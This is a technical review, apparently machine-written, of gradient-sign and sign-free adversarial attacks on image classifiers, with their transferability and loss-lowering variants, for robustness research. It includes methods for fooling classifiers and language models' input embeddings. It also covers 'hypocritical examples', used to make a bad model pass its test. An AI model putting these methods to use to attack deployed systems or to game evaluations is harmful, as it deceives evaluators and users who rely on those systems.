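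Experiments should measure perturbation sizes on the finished images, after clipping and rounding. In Ismalej and colleagues' data, a sign step of 8/255 on 784 pixels would have an ℓ2 size of 0.878 without clipping or rounding, but the measured average is 0.666. The total change is equivalent to only about 455 pixels moving the full distance, mainly because a black pixel can't get any darker. Clipping also shortened their ℓ2-normalised steps from a nominal length of 1 to 0.758.

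A limit on each pixel can cause a similar error. Cheng and colleagues scale the raw gradient to the same ℓ2 length as the sign step, then clip each change to the ℓ∞ limit. In a single step of size ε, if the gradient's components follow a normal distribution, about 32% of the changes exceed ε before clipping, and the clipped step has only 72% of the sign step's length. This is therefore not a comparison at equal ℓ2 length. To first order, the clipped step still achieves 86% of the sign step's gain, so it gains more per unit of length.

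Searching for the smallest successful step, as Rozsa and colleagues did, is a good alternative to fixing a size because it gives each attack the length it needs on each image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for the library of that name, describes a simpler search that increases ε in equal increments until the label changes or ε reaches a maximum. The increments have to be small, because a search that skips a narrow region of wrong labels would overestimate the smallest successful step or find none.

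Experiments also need to report failed searches. Rozsa, Günther and Boult write that the search can fail because the gradient is exactly zero for every pixel or because no step along the direction changes the label. If an attack fails on the most robust images, averaging only over its successes makes its perturbations look smaller than they should.

### How accurate do the signs have to be?

A wrong sign removes much of the gain if the pixel's derivative is large, and almost none if it is tiny.

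Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, tested a noisy version of FGSM on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With correct signs for the 30% of components with the largest derivatives and random signs for the rest, the attack made the networks misclassify about 70% of the images. The linear calculation makes this less surprising, because if the derivatives follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% account for about 58% of the first-order gain, and the random signs add nothing on average.

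The gradient magnitudes are useful even for a sign attack, because they show which pixels would weaken the attack most if their signs were wrong. This is different from using them to decide how far each pixel should move.

An attacker can find useful signs without any gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's black-box attack, SignHunter, starts with a random pattern of signs and queries the model for the loss. It then flips all the signs, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping only the flips that don't lower the loss. Against a standard MNIST network, it needed 12 queries on average. By the twelfth query, the search has only started flipping eighths of the image, so a very rough pattern was often enough.

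In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace the backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the input gradient from the network's internal activity during the forward pass, and then take the sign of the prediction. They tested this on three language models, whose input vectors a gradient step can shift much as it shifts pixels. On the main set of test inputs, FGSM with the exact gradient succeeded 12.6%, 24.5% and 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.8%, 11.6% and 15.4% for the predicted version. However, the predicted version found successful attacks more than five times as fast.

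The predictions were poor. In a related test on one of the models, using an ℓ2-normalised step, they got the sign right for only 59% to 65% of components, compared with 50% for guessing. If the mistakes were unrelated to the size of the derivatives, a sign step with 61% of its signs correct would achieve only 22% of its full first-order gain. For an image of 3,072 numbers with normally distributed derivatives, that would still be about ten times the typical effect of random signs with the same ℓ∞ size.

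The attack tolerates only limited imprecision. On a second, smaller set of inputs, exact FGSM succeeded 6%, 22% and 6% of the time, compared with 0%, 4% and 0% for the predicted version. Ciosek and colleagues also point out that the regression needs retraining when the model or the kind of input changes.

Ciosek and colleagues' results for the exact gradient provide another comparison between the sign step and the ℓ2-normalised step. The sign step did better on all three models in the main test, most clearly on the second (24.5% against 6.1%). However, they chose a separate ε for each norm to make the *predicted* attacks productive, so the exact steps may have had quite unequal sizes.

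More accurate signs didn't always make a better attack. In the ℓ2 test on the main set, the exact gradient succeeded on 6.1% of inputs, and a predictor with 61.0% correct signs succeeded on 12.6%. A predictor fitted to the other set of inputs had 59.4% correct signs but succeeded on 20.7%. One possible reason is that the regression learns from gradients scaled to the same length for each word or word fragment, so its steps may spread the change more evenly over the input than the exact gradient does.

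## Experiments with sign-free steps in repeated and transferred attacks

The argument for the sign step weakens when an attack takes several steps, because the per-pixel limit then applies to the total change rather than to each step. With ε = 8/255, the first step can change one pixel by seven brightness levels and another by one, as long as no pixel ends up more than eight levels from its original value. The attack also recomputes the gradient after every step, so later steps can correct a poor direction.

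If the loss were perfectly linear, enough raw steps, or one very long raw step, would take every pixel to its limit and produce the same perturbation as FGSM. Any lasting difference between repeated sign steps and repeated raw steps must therefore come from curvature in the loss or from stopping before every pixel has reached its limit.

Clipping causes a separate problem for raw steps because it can erase differences in gradient strength. If one pixel's steps add up to 20 levels and another's to 9, clipping at ε = 8/255 leaves both at 8 before the next step.

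### Raw Gradient Descent

Yang and colleagues designed Raw Gradient Descent (RGD) to avoid this loss of information. They compare three rules for updating the perturbation δ, where clip(δ) limits every feature to between −ε and ε, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the clipped point $x + \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PGD:}\quad & \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\\
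\text{Naive raw steps:}\quad & \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t) + \alpha\, g_t\\
\text{RGD:}\quad & \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\, g_t
\end{aligned}$$

RGD keeps a hidden, unclipped perturbation and clips only the copy that it adds to the image. Suppose the limit is 8 levels and three successive raw steps push a pixel by +20, +10 and −6. With naive raw steps, which clip the perturbation itself each time, the pixel's total change is 8, then 8, then 2. With RGD, the hidden value is 20, then 30, then 24, so the actual change stays at 8 despite the weaker third step in the opposite direction.

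When RGD starts from the clean image, its hidden perturbation is α times the sum of all the gradients so far. With a very large α, nearly every pixel would sit at +ε or −ε according to the sign of that sum. RGD therefore applies something close to a sign function to the accumulated gradient, so it isn't entirely sign-free. Any advantage over PGD could come from accumulating gradients rather than from keeping their magnitudes. Testing PGD with its own hidden perturbation would help separate these explanations, but it isn't one of the three rules.

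Yang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a single output and the loss *J* = ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². With output weights $w_1$, hidden-layer weights $w_2$ and absolute values taken element by element, the theorem limits what one step can gain:

$$J_{t+1}-J_t \le \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\,|w_1^{\top}|\,|w_2|\,\big|\mathrm{clip}(\delta_{t+1})-\mathrm{clip}(\delta_t)\big|\,\big(\sqrt{J_{t+1}}+\sqrt{J_t}\big)$$

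They conclude that a step raises the loss more when it moves the pixels further and starts from a higher loss. But the inequality behind this conclusion is only an upper bound, so it also holds for a long step in a direction that doesn't raise the loss. Dividing both sides by the sum of the square roots leaves only the statement that √*J* can't rise by more than the weights and the distance moved allow. The bound also doesn't cover the deep classifiers with cross-entropy loss that they attack.

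### The seven-step test

The main illustration is the seven-step attack from the previous section, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255.

| Rule | Accuracy after 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps | Average pixel movement in step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.8% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 86.9% | 0.8 levels |
| Naive raw steps | 50.4% | 45.6% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 1.2 levels |
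| RGD | 47.6% | 44.0% | 42.9% | 70.6% | 0.4 levels |

Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of naive raw steps to the many pixels that never reach the limit. That is plausible, but reaching the limit can't be the only factor, because RGD does better than PGD with fewer pixels at the limit. Moving pixels further in a step also doesn't guarantee a larger drop in accuracy. In the seventh step, the naive attack moves pixels the most but lowers accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for PGD.

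RGD's lead is largest in the first few steps, but the figures after one step aren't a fair test of FGSM, partly because PGD and the raw attacks started from different points. Each rule's step size was also chosen by a grid search, and the share of PGD's pixels at the limit implies that its step was only about 0.63ε, or five brightness levels. By the seventh step, changing the starting point shifts each rule's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

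RGD's gains over PGD are small in the paper's main table, which covers 19 combinations of network and ε on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. RGD lowers accuracy by 0 to 1.15 points more than PGD does, and by less than half a point more in 16 of the 19 cases. Results varied little across five random seeds, so most of these differences are probably real, but few are large enough to change an assessment of a defence. RGD more clearly outperforms naive raw steps, beating them in all 19 cases by up to 5.7 points, which is good evidence that clipping the stored perturbation harms a raw attack.

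The advantage over PGD shrinks further with more steps. When Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two of 100 steps in the self-tuning version of PGD from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points.

The differences in adversarial training are much larger, and harder to believe. Networks trained on RGD examples scored 1.7 to 16.8 points higher under ten-step PGD than networks trained on PGD examples, but the PGD baselines look weak. Two ResNets that Yang and colleagues trained on PGD examples scored 29.3% and 38.2%, while the ready-made network in the seven-step test scored 43.2%. Since the two attacks are nearly equal in strength, a poorly tuned baseline seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a real advantage of training on RGD examples.

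The original RGD paper is a more reliable source for the update rule than *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, which prints a version that divides the gradient by its largest component and clips the stored image at every step. That version is close to the naive attack that RGD was meant to replace.

RGD helps more in transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues computed ten-step attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the success rate against an undefended DenseNet-121 was 65.7% for PGD, 43.1% for naive raw steps and 79.7% for RGD. Across all the undefended targets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, RGD gained 3.5 to 14 points over PGD, although it fooled the source network slightly less often. Against adversarially trained targets, it gained 0.6 to 5.6 points. These tests compare RGD with plain PGD, but attackers who want their attacks to transfer usually add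 momentum.

### Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods

Cheng and colleagues designed their Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods (FGNM) mainly for transfer. At each step they multiply the gradient by a scale factor ζ instead of taking its sign, and then clip the total change at ε. They propose two ways to choose ζ:

- The equal-length rule sets ζ = ‖sign(*g*)‖₂/‖*g*‖₂, which gives the step the same ℓ2 size as a sign step.
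- The ranked rule sorts the values of 1/|*g*ᵢ| from largest to smallest and uses the *K*-th as ζ. The feature with the *K*-th smallest derivative then moves by exactly α, and features with larger derivatives move further.

The table applies both rules to the earlier four-feature gradient, (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1), with α = 0.01 and *K* = 2. The last column assumes a linear loss and ten steps, with clipping at ε = 0.1.

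| Step | Change in the first step | ℓ2 size | Gain, first step | Gain after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (0.010, −0.010, 0.010, −0.010) | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.120 |
| Equal-length rule | (0.017, −0.008, 0.006, −0.003) | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| Ranked rule | (0.030, −0.015, 0.010, −0.005) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.115 |

Cheng and colleagues argue that, until clipping begins, the equal-length rule always raises the loss at least as much as the sign step. This is correct to first order, but only because both steps have the same ℓ2 length and single features can move further than α, as the first feature does here.

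In a repeated attack, a feature can exceed α, so the sign-free attack's early lead is real, but it doesn't last on a linear loss. The first feature reaches its limit during the sixth step, and the sign attack is ahead from the eighth step onwards. Cheng and colleagues extend their claim to the whole attack, arguing that a partly clipped step usually stays closer to the gradient than a sign step does, but this example shows that their argument can fail.

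Real networks behave differently from the example. With the equal-length rule, at most 0.8% of the changes passed the limit in the steps that Cheng and colleagues examined. Far more would have passed it by the last step if the gradient had stayed the same. The gradient must therefore change direction substantially during the attack, so the linear calculation poorly predicts the outcome of either kind of attack.

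### How well the rescaled gradients transfer

Cheng and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models, using 1,000 ImageNet-like images, ten steps and ε = 16/255. The table gives their average success rates for attacks computed on Inception v3. The momentum method, introduced by Dong and colleagues, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum.

| Attack | Four undefended targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
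|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| Equal-length rule | 32.9% | 16.7% |
| Ranked rule | 40.5% | 16.4% |
| Momentum with sign | 49.4% | 17.9% |
| Momentum with equal-length rule | 49.6% | 19.6% |
| Momentum with ranked rule | 53.5% | 19.0% |

Both rules help a lot without momentum, but with it the equal-length rule makes almost no difference on undefended targets and the ranked rule adds about four points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that momentum makes the summed gradients so large that clipping distorts them; clipping affected 15% of the changes by the tenth step. Alternatively, momentum and sign-free steps may fix much the same fault, in which case combining them should help little.

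The ranked rule's results are probably too optimistic, because Cheng and colleagues chose *K* by testing on the target networks. They tried values across the whole range and kept those with the best average success, which were 120,000 for undefended targets and 200,000 for adversarially trained ones. An attacker who can't test on the targets couldn't choose *K* this way. Each image has 268,203 numbers, so with *K* = 120,000 the step, which is not clipped, also moves about 55% of them further than α.

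The ranked rule therefore makes larger perturbations within the same ℓ∞ limit. Cheng and colleagues report that its noise on Inception v3 has an average ℓ2 size of about 35, compared with 20 for repeated sign steps and 46 for momentum with the sign. Transfer success rises with noise size across these three methods, so much of the ranked rule's advantage could come from size. The equal-length rule is better evidence for the raw direction, because it transfers better than repeated sign steps even though its noise is slightly smaller, at about 18.5.

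Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, propose a simpler scheme that multiplies the gradient by a constant, chosen on images separate from the test set. On CIFAR-10 with momentum, this raised transfer success from one network to seven other undefended ones by 3 to 4 points. On ImageNet, adding it to an attack that smooths the gradient raised success against other undefended networks by 1.5 to 4.2 points, while the average change per pixel fell from 10.3 to 8.9 levels. They also trained a small network to choose the multiplier for each image and step. This network needs at least two known classifiers, because with only one it learned to make the multiplier as large as possible, and transfer dropped sharply. On CIFAR-10 its multipliers averaged close to the hand-picked value of 8 and worked about equally well, so its main benefit is avoiding the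 manual search. They also argue on theoretical grounds for small multipliers, because these reduce interactions between pixels. However, the argument leaves out clipping, and an attack that changed nothing would also do very well by that measure alone.

### Why one step can transfer better than ten

Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 that repeated attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks, even though they fool the source network more often. The usual explanation is that repeated attacks overfit, because each new gradient fits the perturbation more closely to details of the source network that other networks don't share.

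With plain sign steps, a single step still transfers better than repeated steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, re-ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They tested single-step and repeated gradient attacks on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the source model and ε = 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ten repeated steps. But FGSM did better against all twelve other models, seven undefended and five defended, with an average success rate of 28.7% compared with 21.7%.

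*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sign steps in attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. The success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps, not one, and fell to 15.5% with twenty.

Overfitting may not be the only cause, because the perturbations also differ in size. Ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel the full distance only if its derivative keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is positive in seven steps and negative in three, the pixel moves a net 0.4ε, compared with ε under FGSM. This would also help explain why momentum, which keeps the signs steadier, more than doubled the size of the noise in Cheng and colleagues' measurements. Size can't explain everything, since the equal-length rule and Yuan and colleagues' constant multiplier both improved transfer with smaller perturbations. Comparing FGSM with repeated attacks at equal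 ℓ2 size would show how much of its advantage remains.

FGSM is no longer a good choice for transfer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding momentum to the repeated attack raised its average success rate on the twelve other models to 33.1%. The strongest attack in the same group, which looks for places where the loss is high over a whole neighbourhood, averaged 75.7%. However, FGSM did better than the momentum attack against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, succeeding 15.8% of the time compared with 13.3%.

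### Independent tests and newer attacks

The inventors of an attack usually choose which attacks to compare it with, so Wang and colleagues' benchmark is useful. In it, several attacks do worse than an older one that their inventors could have used as a baseline. Its table of gradient-based attacks omits RGD, FGNM and adaptive scaling but includes four other attacks that replace or soften the sign. The next table compares each of the four with the most similar sign attack, using averages over the same twelve models.

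| Replacement for the sign | Success | Similar sign attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs weighted in steps by gradient size | 25.7% | Repeated sign steps | 21.7% |
| Adaptive step sizes, with momentum | 34.9% | Momentum | 33.1% |
| A smooth tanh curve, with momentum | 31.0% | Momentum | 33.1% |
| Gradients rescaled by their logarithm, averaged over nearby points | 50.1% | Momentum with gradients from nearby points | 48.8% |

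Keeping some information about gradient magnitude seems to help repeated attacks without momentum by a few points. With momentum, the differences are small and don't consistently favor either approach. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs matters far more than the choice between sign and magnitude. The attacks being compared also differ in other ways, so a gap of one or two points means little.

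The method that Tao and colleagues propose is another recent alternative. They rewrite the sign step as a raw step in which each pixel has its own multiplier, α/|*g*ᵢ|. This multiplier grows as the derivative shrinks, so pixels keep jumping by the full α even when the attack is close to a maximum. Their fix is to let each pixel's multiplier only fall. If a pixel's accumulated gradient is 2, then 4, then 1, the pixel moves by α, α and α/4. (The printed algorithm also scales each gradient so that its absolute values sum to 1. On an image of 150,528 numbers this would make the steps far too small to matter, so the actual code presumably scales them differently.)

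With ResNet-50 as the source, this change raised the momentum attack's success on six other undefended networks by between 0.2 and 7.8 points. Tao and colleagues also added it to the neighbourhood-seeking attack that did best among the gradient-based attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests. Success rose on four networks but fell on two vision transformers, from 65.3% to 58.7% on one of them. Tao and colleagues used grid search to choose the new method's base step, which is two to four times as long as the usual ε/10, but kept the older attacks at their standard settings. Part of the gain may therefore come from longer steps, which would be easy to check by running the ordinary momentum attack with the same step length.

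Sign steps are still standard practice. Tao and colleagues call sign-based attacks the "de facto standard", and Wang and colleagues use momentum with the sign as the default base for most other kinds of transfer attack. Yang and colleagues note that AutoAttack also uses the sign. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026), which attacks commercial models that take both images and text, uses repeated sign steps too. According to its supplementary proof, a better raw direction gives a better sign step only if taking signs doesn't change the movement too much. Smaller steps don't ensure that this condition holds, because the distortion may shrink no faster than the advantage of the better direction.

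## Experiments that move the input the opposite way, to lower the loss

A small loss-lowering step makes little difference to an image that the classifier already labels correctly. If the classifier mislabels the image, the step can show how close the image is to the region with the correct label. For small ε, the linear approximation predicts that the step lowers the loss by as much as an ordinary attack of the same size raises it, and comparing the two tests this prediction. Repeating the step many times shows how much an image can change while its label stays the same.

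### Cooperative examples

In the same 2020 paper as their sign and raw-gradient attacks, Agarwal and colleagues also tried to correct a classifier's mistakes. They took the test images that a network misclassified and subtracted either ε·sign(*g*) or ε·*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss for the true label. They called the images that the network then got right "cooperative examples". They did not change the images that the network had already classified correctly, so the error rate could not rise. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still got wrong.

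| ε | AlexNet, sign | AlexNet, raw | ResNet-18, sign | ResNet-18, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.46% | 36.46% | 16.57% | 16.57% |
| 0.02 | 4.29% | – | 0.55% | 1.21% |
| 0.05 | 5.17% | 7.51% | 3.25% | 3.56% |
| 0.10 | 6.87% | 4.67% | 8.20% | 6.75% |
| 0.15 | 8.18% | 4.56% | 10.27% | 8.78% |
| 0.30 | 11.42% | 5.30% | 12.14% | 11.83% |

At ε = 0.02, or about five brightness levels, the sign step corrects 88% of AlexNet's errors and 97% of ResNet-18's. Longer steps do worse. At ε = 0.30, AlexNet again misclassifies at least 713 of the 10,000 images that it got right after the short step. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that perceptible noise may be the reason. Overshoot explains the result at least as well, since a better search within the larger limit would have kept those images correctly classified.

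With raw steps, ε can be larger on AlexNet, where the error is lowest at 0.15 and hardly rises after that. On ResNet-18, the error is lowest at 0.01, the smallest value tried, and then rises almost as fast as with sign steps. This fits the earlier evidence that ResNet-18's gradients were much longer than AlexNet's, so the same ε gave a longer step. As with the attacks, the perturbation sizes are missing, so these results don't show whether keeping the gradient's magnitudes helps.

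### Does the loss fall as readily as it rises?

A misclassified image tests the predicted symmetry better than a confidently correct one because its loss can fall further. Suppose the earlier logistic model, with 784 weights of size 0.05, gives an input's true label a probability of only 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the ordinary sign step raises the loss by 3.91 and the reverse step lowers it by 3.52, while the linear prediction is 3.88 for both. The reverse step raises the true label's probability only to 0.34, so the input is still misclassified. Correcting it takes an ε of about 0.117.

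Error rates are therefore at most an indirect measure of the loss's symmetry, but they show which labels are easier to change. At ε = 0.05, the reverse sign step corrects 86% of AlexNet's errors on MNIST, while the ordinary attack makes only 14% of its correct answers wrong. On CIFAR-10, the reverse step also corrects 86% of the errors, but the attack makes nearly all the correct answers wrong. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 46% and 97%.

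A network is usually less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, especially on easy data such as MNIST, so a short step can reverse them. This probably makes errors easier to correct, but the need to reach one particular class probably makes them harder to correct. An attack succeeds with any wrong label, of which CIFAR-100 has 99.

Two-class problems remove the second of these effects. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained 40 networks on photographs of faces, one for each yes-or-no attribute such as "young" or "wearing a necklace". For 1,000 training images, they searched along the sign of the gradient, and along the raw gradient of the network's score, for the smallest change that reversed the answer. They kept only changes that counted as imperceptible under their perceptual score, PASS. Nearly 73% of the misclassified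 training images could be corrected this way, and wrong answers were easier to reverse than right ones.

They called these images "natural adversarial" samples and were surprised that the network still misclassified many of them after further training, since a small change to the weights should have been enough to correct them. This can happen because a weight change that corrects one face also affects the network's answers for other faces.

 

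### Why the step can't correct errors in use

Agarwal and colleagues present the reverse step as a defence, but it needs the true label both to pick out the misclassified images and to compute the gradient. Someone who already has the true label does not need the classifier. The step is useful as a diagnostic on labelled test data, and the error rates in the table support only that use.

Using the classifier's predicted label as the substitute fails, as a two-class example shows. The earlier four-feature model, with *w* = (−1.2, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2), predicts +1 when its score *w*·*x* + *b* is positive. If an input's true label is +1 but its score is −0.2, the model gives the right label a probability of 0.45. A sign step with ε = 0.1 moves the score by 0.24.

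- Towards the true label, the score becomes 0.04, the probability of +1 rises to 0.51, and the answer is now right.
- Towards the predicted label, the score becomes −0.44, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 0.55 to 0.61.

Another input with a score of −0.2 may belong to class −1. The model's output is the same for both inputs, so it can't be used to tell which one needs the opposite step. Adding more classes doesn't help, because a small enough step towards the top label leaves that label on top.

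### Hypocritical examples

The person who supplies a test set does have the labels. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, point out that this person could use loss-lowering steps to make a bad model pass its test. They call a misclassified image a "hypocritical example" if a small change makes the model classify it correctly. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after repeated steps towards the true label, with ε = 8/255.

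| Model | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, trained on random labels | 9.8% | 100% |
| Fully connected network, untrained | 8.56% | 99.56% |
| Wide ResNet, untrained | 10.06% | 40.64% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.08% | 96.92% |

A tester who saw only the perturbed images could not tell the first two models apart, though one of them performs no better than guessing.

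These results also weaken cooperative examples as evidence that a network had nearly found the right answer. Even in the untrained network, a small change gives almost every image its true label. In most undefended networks, a small change can move an image into any class, including the right one.

A fairer test compares steps towards the true label with steps towards other classes. Tao, Feng and colleagues did this for adversarially trained models, starting from images that the models misclassified. Steps towards the true label succeeded much more often than steps towards a fixed target class, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a 200-class set of small photographs). For these models, misclassified images therefore tend to lie nearer to the true class than to the fixed target. A stricter control would aim at the most probable wrong class other than the one predicted, since a fixed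 target class often looks nothing like the image.

Adversarial training leaves fewer errors that loss-lowering changes can hide, but on CIFAR-10 such changes can still hide about 81% of the model's errors. Tao, Feng and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which counts a misclassified image as an error under attack whether or not a small change would correct it, and so doesn't directly penalise such corrections. Their own method penalises changes in the prediction under loss-lowering steps. It gave a better trade-off between clean errors and hidden errors than TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any change in the prediction, but it didn't remove the problem. For a special architecture called an ℓ∞-dist net, nearly half of the errors came with a guarantee that no attack within the limit could hide them.

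The threat is narrower than the 100% figures suggest, because the cheat has to edit the test images after the model is final and, in these experiments, has access to its gradients. Tao, Feng and colleagues leave open how well the images would work on a model that the cheat can't inspect. A tester can prevent the attack by collecting new images and keeping them private.

### Unadversarial objects

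A designer can also know the label honestly. Someone who builds a landing pad for a drone knows that it is a landing pad, and can choose its surface to suit the drone's vision system. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed stickers and surface textures on this principle. To make a sticker for a class, they repeat four steps:

1. Take a training image of that class.
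2. Paste the sticker onto it at a random position, angle and size.
3. Compute the gradient of the true label's loss with respect to the sticker's pixels.
4. Move those pixels a short distance against the sign of the gradient.

The sticker can have any pattern because no small ε limits the total change. A sticker covering 5% of the picture raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 26.3 percentage points on clean images. The average gain was 31.7 points on images damaged by noise, blur, simulated weather and similar effects, although neither the sticker nor the network was trained on such images. In a simulator, a drone landed more reliably on a pad with an optimised texture.

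Salman and colleagues also printed stickers and taped them to real objects. A network recognised a toy racing car in 22% of photographs without the sticker and 83% with it. The gains were smaller for a coffee pot (39% to 56%), an eggnog container (22% to 44%) and a model plane (67% to 83%). All eight percentages are consistent with 18 photographs of each object without the sticker and 18 with it. If that was the number, the plane went from 12 correct answers to 15, which could be due to chance.

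A "tiger" sticker might make the network predict "tiger" whatever it is stuck to, as adversarial stickers do for their target class. The gain would then come from the network responding to the sticker rather than recognising tigers better. Putting stickers on the wrong objects would test this. The distinction hardly matters for a landing pad, unless somebody else copies the pattern. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs gradients with respect to the object's appearance, or a simulator that can approximate them.

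### Anti-adversary layers

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, defend a classifier by adding a layer in front of it that lowers the loss for the predicted label. The layer takes the classifier's first prediction, moves the image two sign steps towards it, and passes the result to the same classifier. The usual step is 0.15, or about 38 brightness levels, far more than the attacker's 8.

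On CIFAR-10, the layer raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% and left its clean accuracy at 88.25%. The layer required no retraining and produced similar gains on four other defended networks.

The layer reinforces wrong predictions, as the two-class example shows. Suppose an input is classified correctly with a score of 0.1, and an attack with ε = 0.1 moves the score to −0.14. The layer then takes a step of the same size and moves the score further, to −0.38. Any input that fools the original classifier therefore fools the protected one too. Alfarra and colleagues concede this, but regard an attacker who knows about the layer as the least realistic case.

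Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that the layer that moves the input to lower the loss didn't improve accuracy even against attacks that took no account of it. They used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. When they computed attacks on the network without the layer and tried them on both versions, accuracy was 63.7% for both.

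The apparent gain came from the layer's effect on gradients and confidence scores. In the logistic model with 784 weights of 0.05, two steps of 0.15 shift the logit by 11.8. This raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.99999 and reduces the factor 1 − *p* in the cross-entropy gradient from 0.5 to 0.000008. Attacks that follow the loss then have almost no signal to use, although the boundary between the classes has not moved. Croce and colleagues also measured an eightfold increase in computing time.

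(The boundary can move slightly in practice. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 59.37% to 58.42% for one network, presumably because such long steps sometimes overshoot. Croce and colleagues report that these rare changes of label disappear with smaller steps.)

### ODIN and unfamiliar images

A step towards the predicted label can still be useful if nobody expects it to correct the prediction. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use it to detect images unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 must give one of ten answers even for a photograph of a bridge, and it is often confident. Their method, ODIN, works as follows:

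1. Divide the logits by a large number called the temperature, often 1,000, before applying the softmax.
2. Take a very small sign step that raises the probability of the predicted class.
3. Run the network again and read off the highest probability.
4. Reject the image as unfamiliar if that probability is below a threshold.

The step helps because familiar images respond to it more. To first order, it raises the logarithm of the top probability by ε times the ℓ1 norm of that logarithm's gradient, which is the same dual-norm formula that gives FGSM's gain. Liang and colleagues found that this norm tends to be larger for familiar images, even when the starting probabilities are equal. Suppose two images both start at 0.90, with norms of 50 and 20. With ε = 0.0012, the first rises to about 0.96 and the second to about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.94 now separates them. (The temperature is left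 out here to keep the numbers readable.)

In the best-known result, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell CIFAR-10 images from small crops of ImageNet photographs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, a detector that used the plain softmax probability wrongly accepted 34.7% of the ImageNet crops, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, the error rate fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

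ODIN does little when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar images. ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Too large an ε also makes detection worse, probably because the linear approximation stops holding.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the temperature generally improves the separation more than the step does. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects to how Liang and colleagues chose ε. For each test set, they tried 21 values on a sample of the unfamiliar images, but in real use nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like. Liang and colleagues had partly addressed this objection in an appendix, where the choice of tuning images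 made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* keeps the step but chooses its size without any unfamiliar images.

### How far can an image move and keep its label?

All the steps so far were short or had a practical purpose. Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, instead repeat loss-lowering steps until a person can no longer recognise the image, and check whether the network still gives the original label. Their two basic methods are negative iterative FGSM (NI-FGSM) and the negative iterative fast gradient method (NI-FGM):

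$$\begin{aligned}
\text{NI-FGSM:}\quad & x^{t+1} = x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\\
\text{NI-FGM:}\quad & x^{t+1} = x^{t} - \alpha\, g_t/\lVert g_t\rVert_2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the true label's loss at $x^t$. Two other versions add momentum. Nie and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet images that four undefended networks all classified correctly, and took 250 steps with "perturbation sizes" from 1,000 to 10,000.

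Below a size of 2,000, Inception v3 kept the original label for nearly all the images. At 10,000 it kept 80.6% with NI-FGSM and 64.8% with NI-FGM, or 91.7% and 87.0% with momentum. (Fifteen of the sixteen such rates in the main table, which covers four networks, are multiples of 1/108 after rounding. That would be a remarkable coincidence with 1,000 images, so the table may rest on about 108, with margins of error of up to nine points.)

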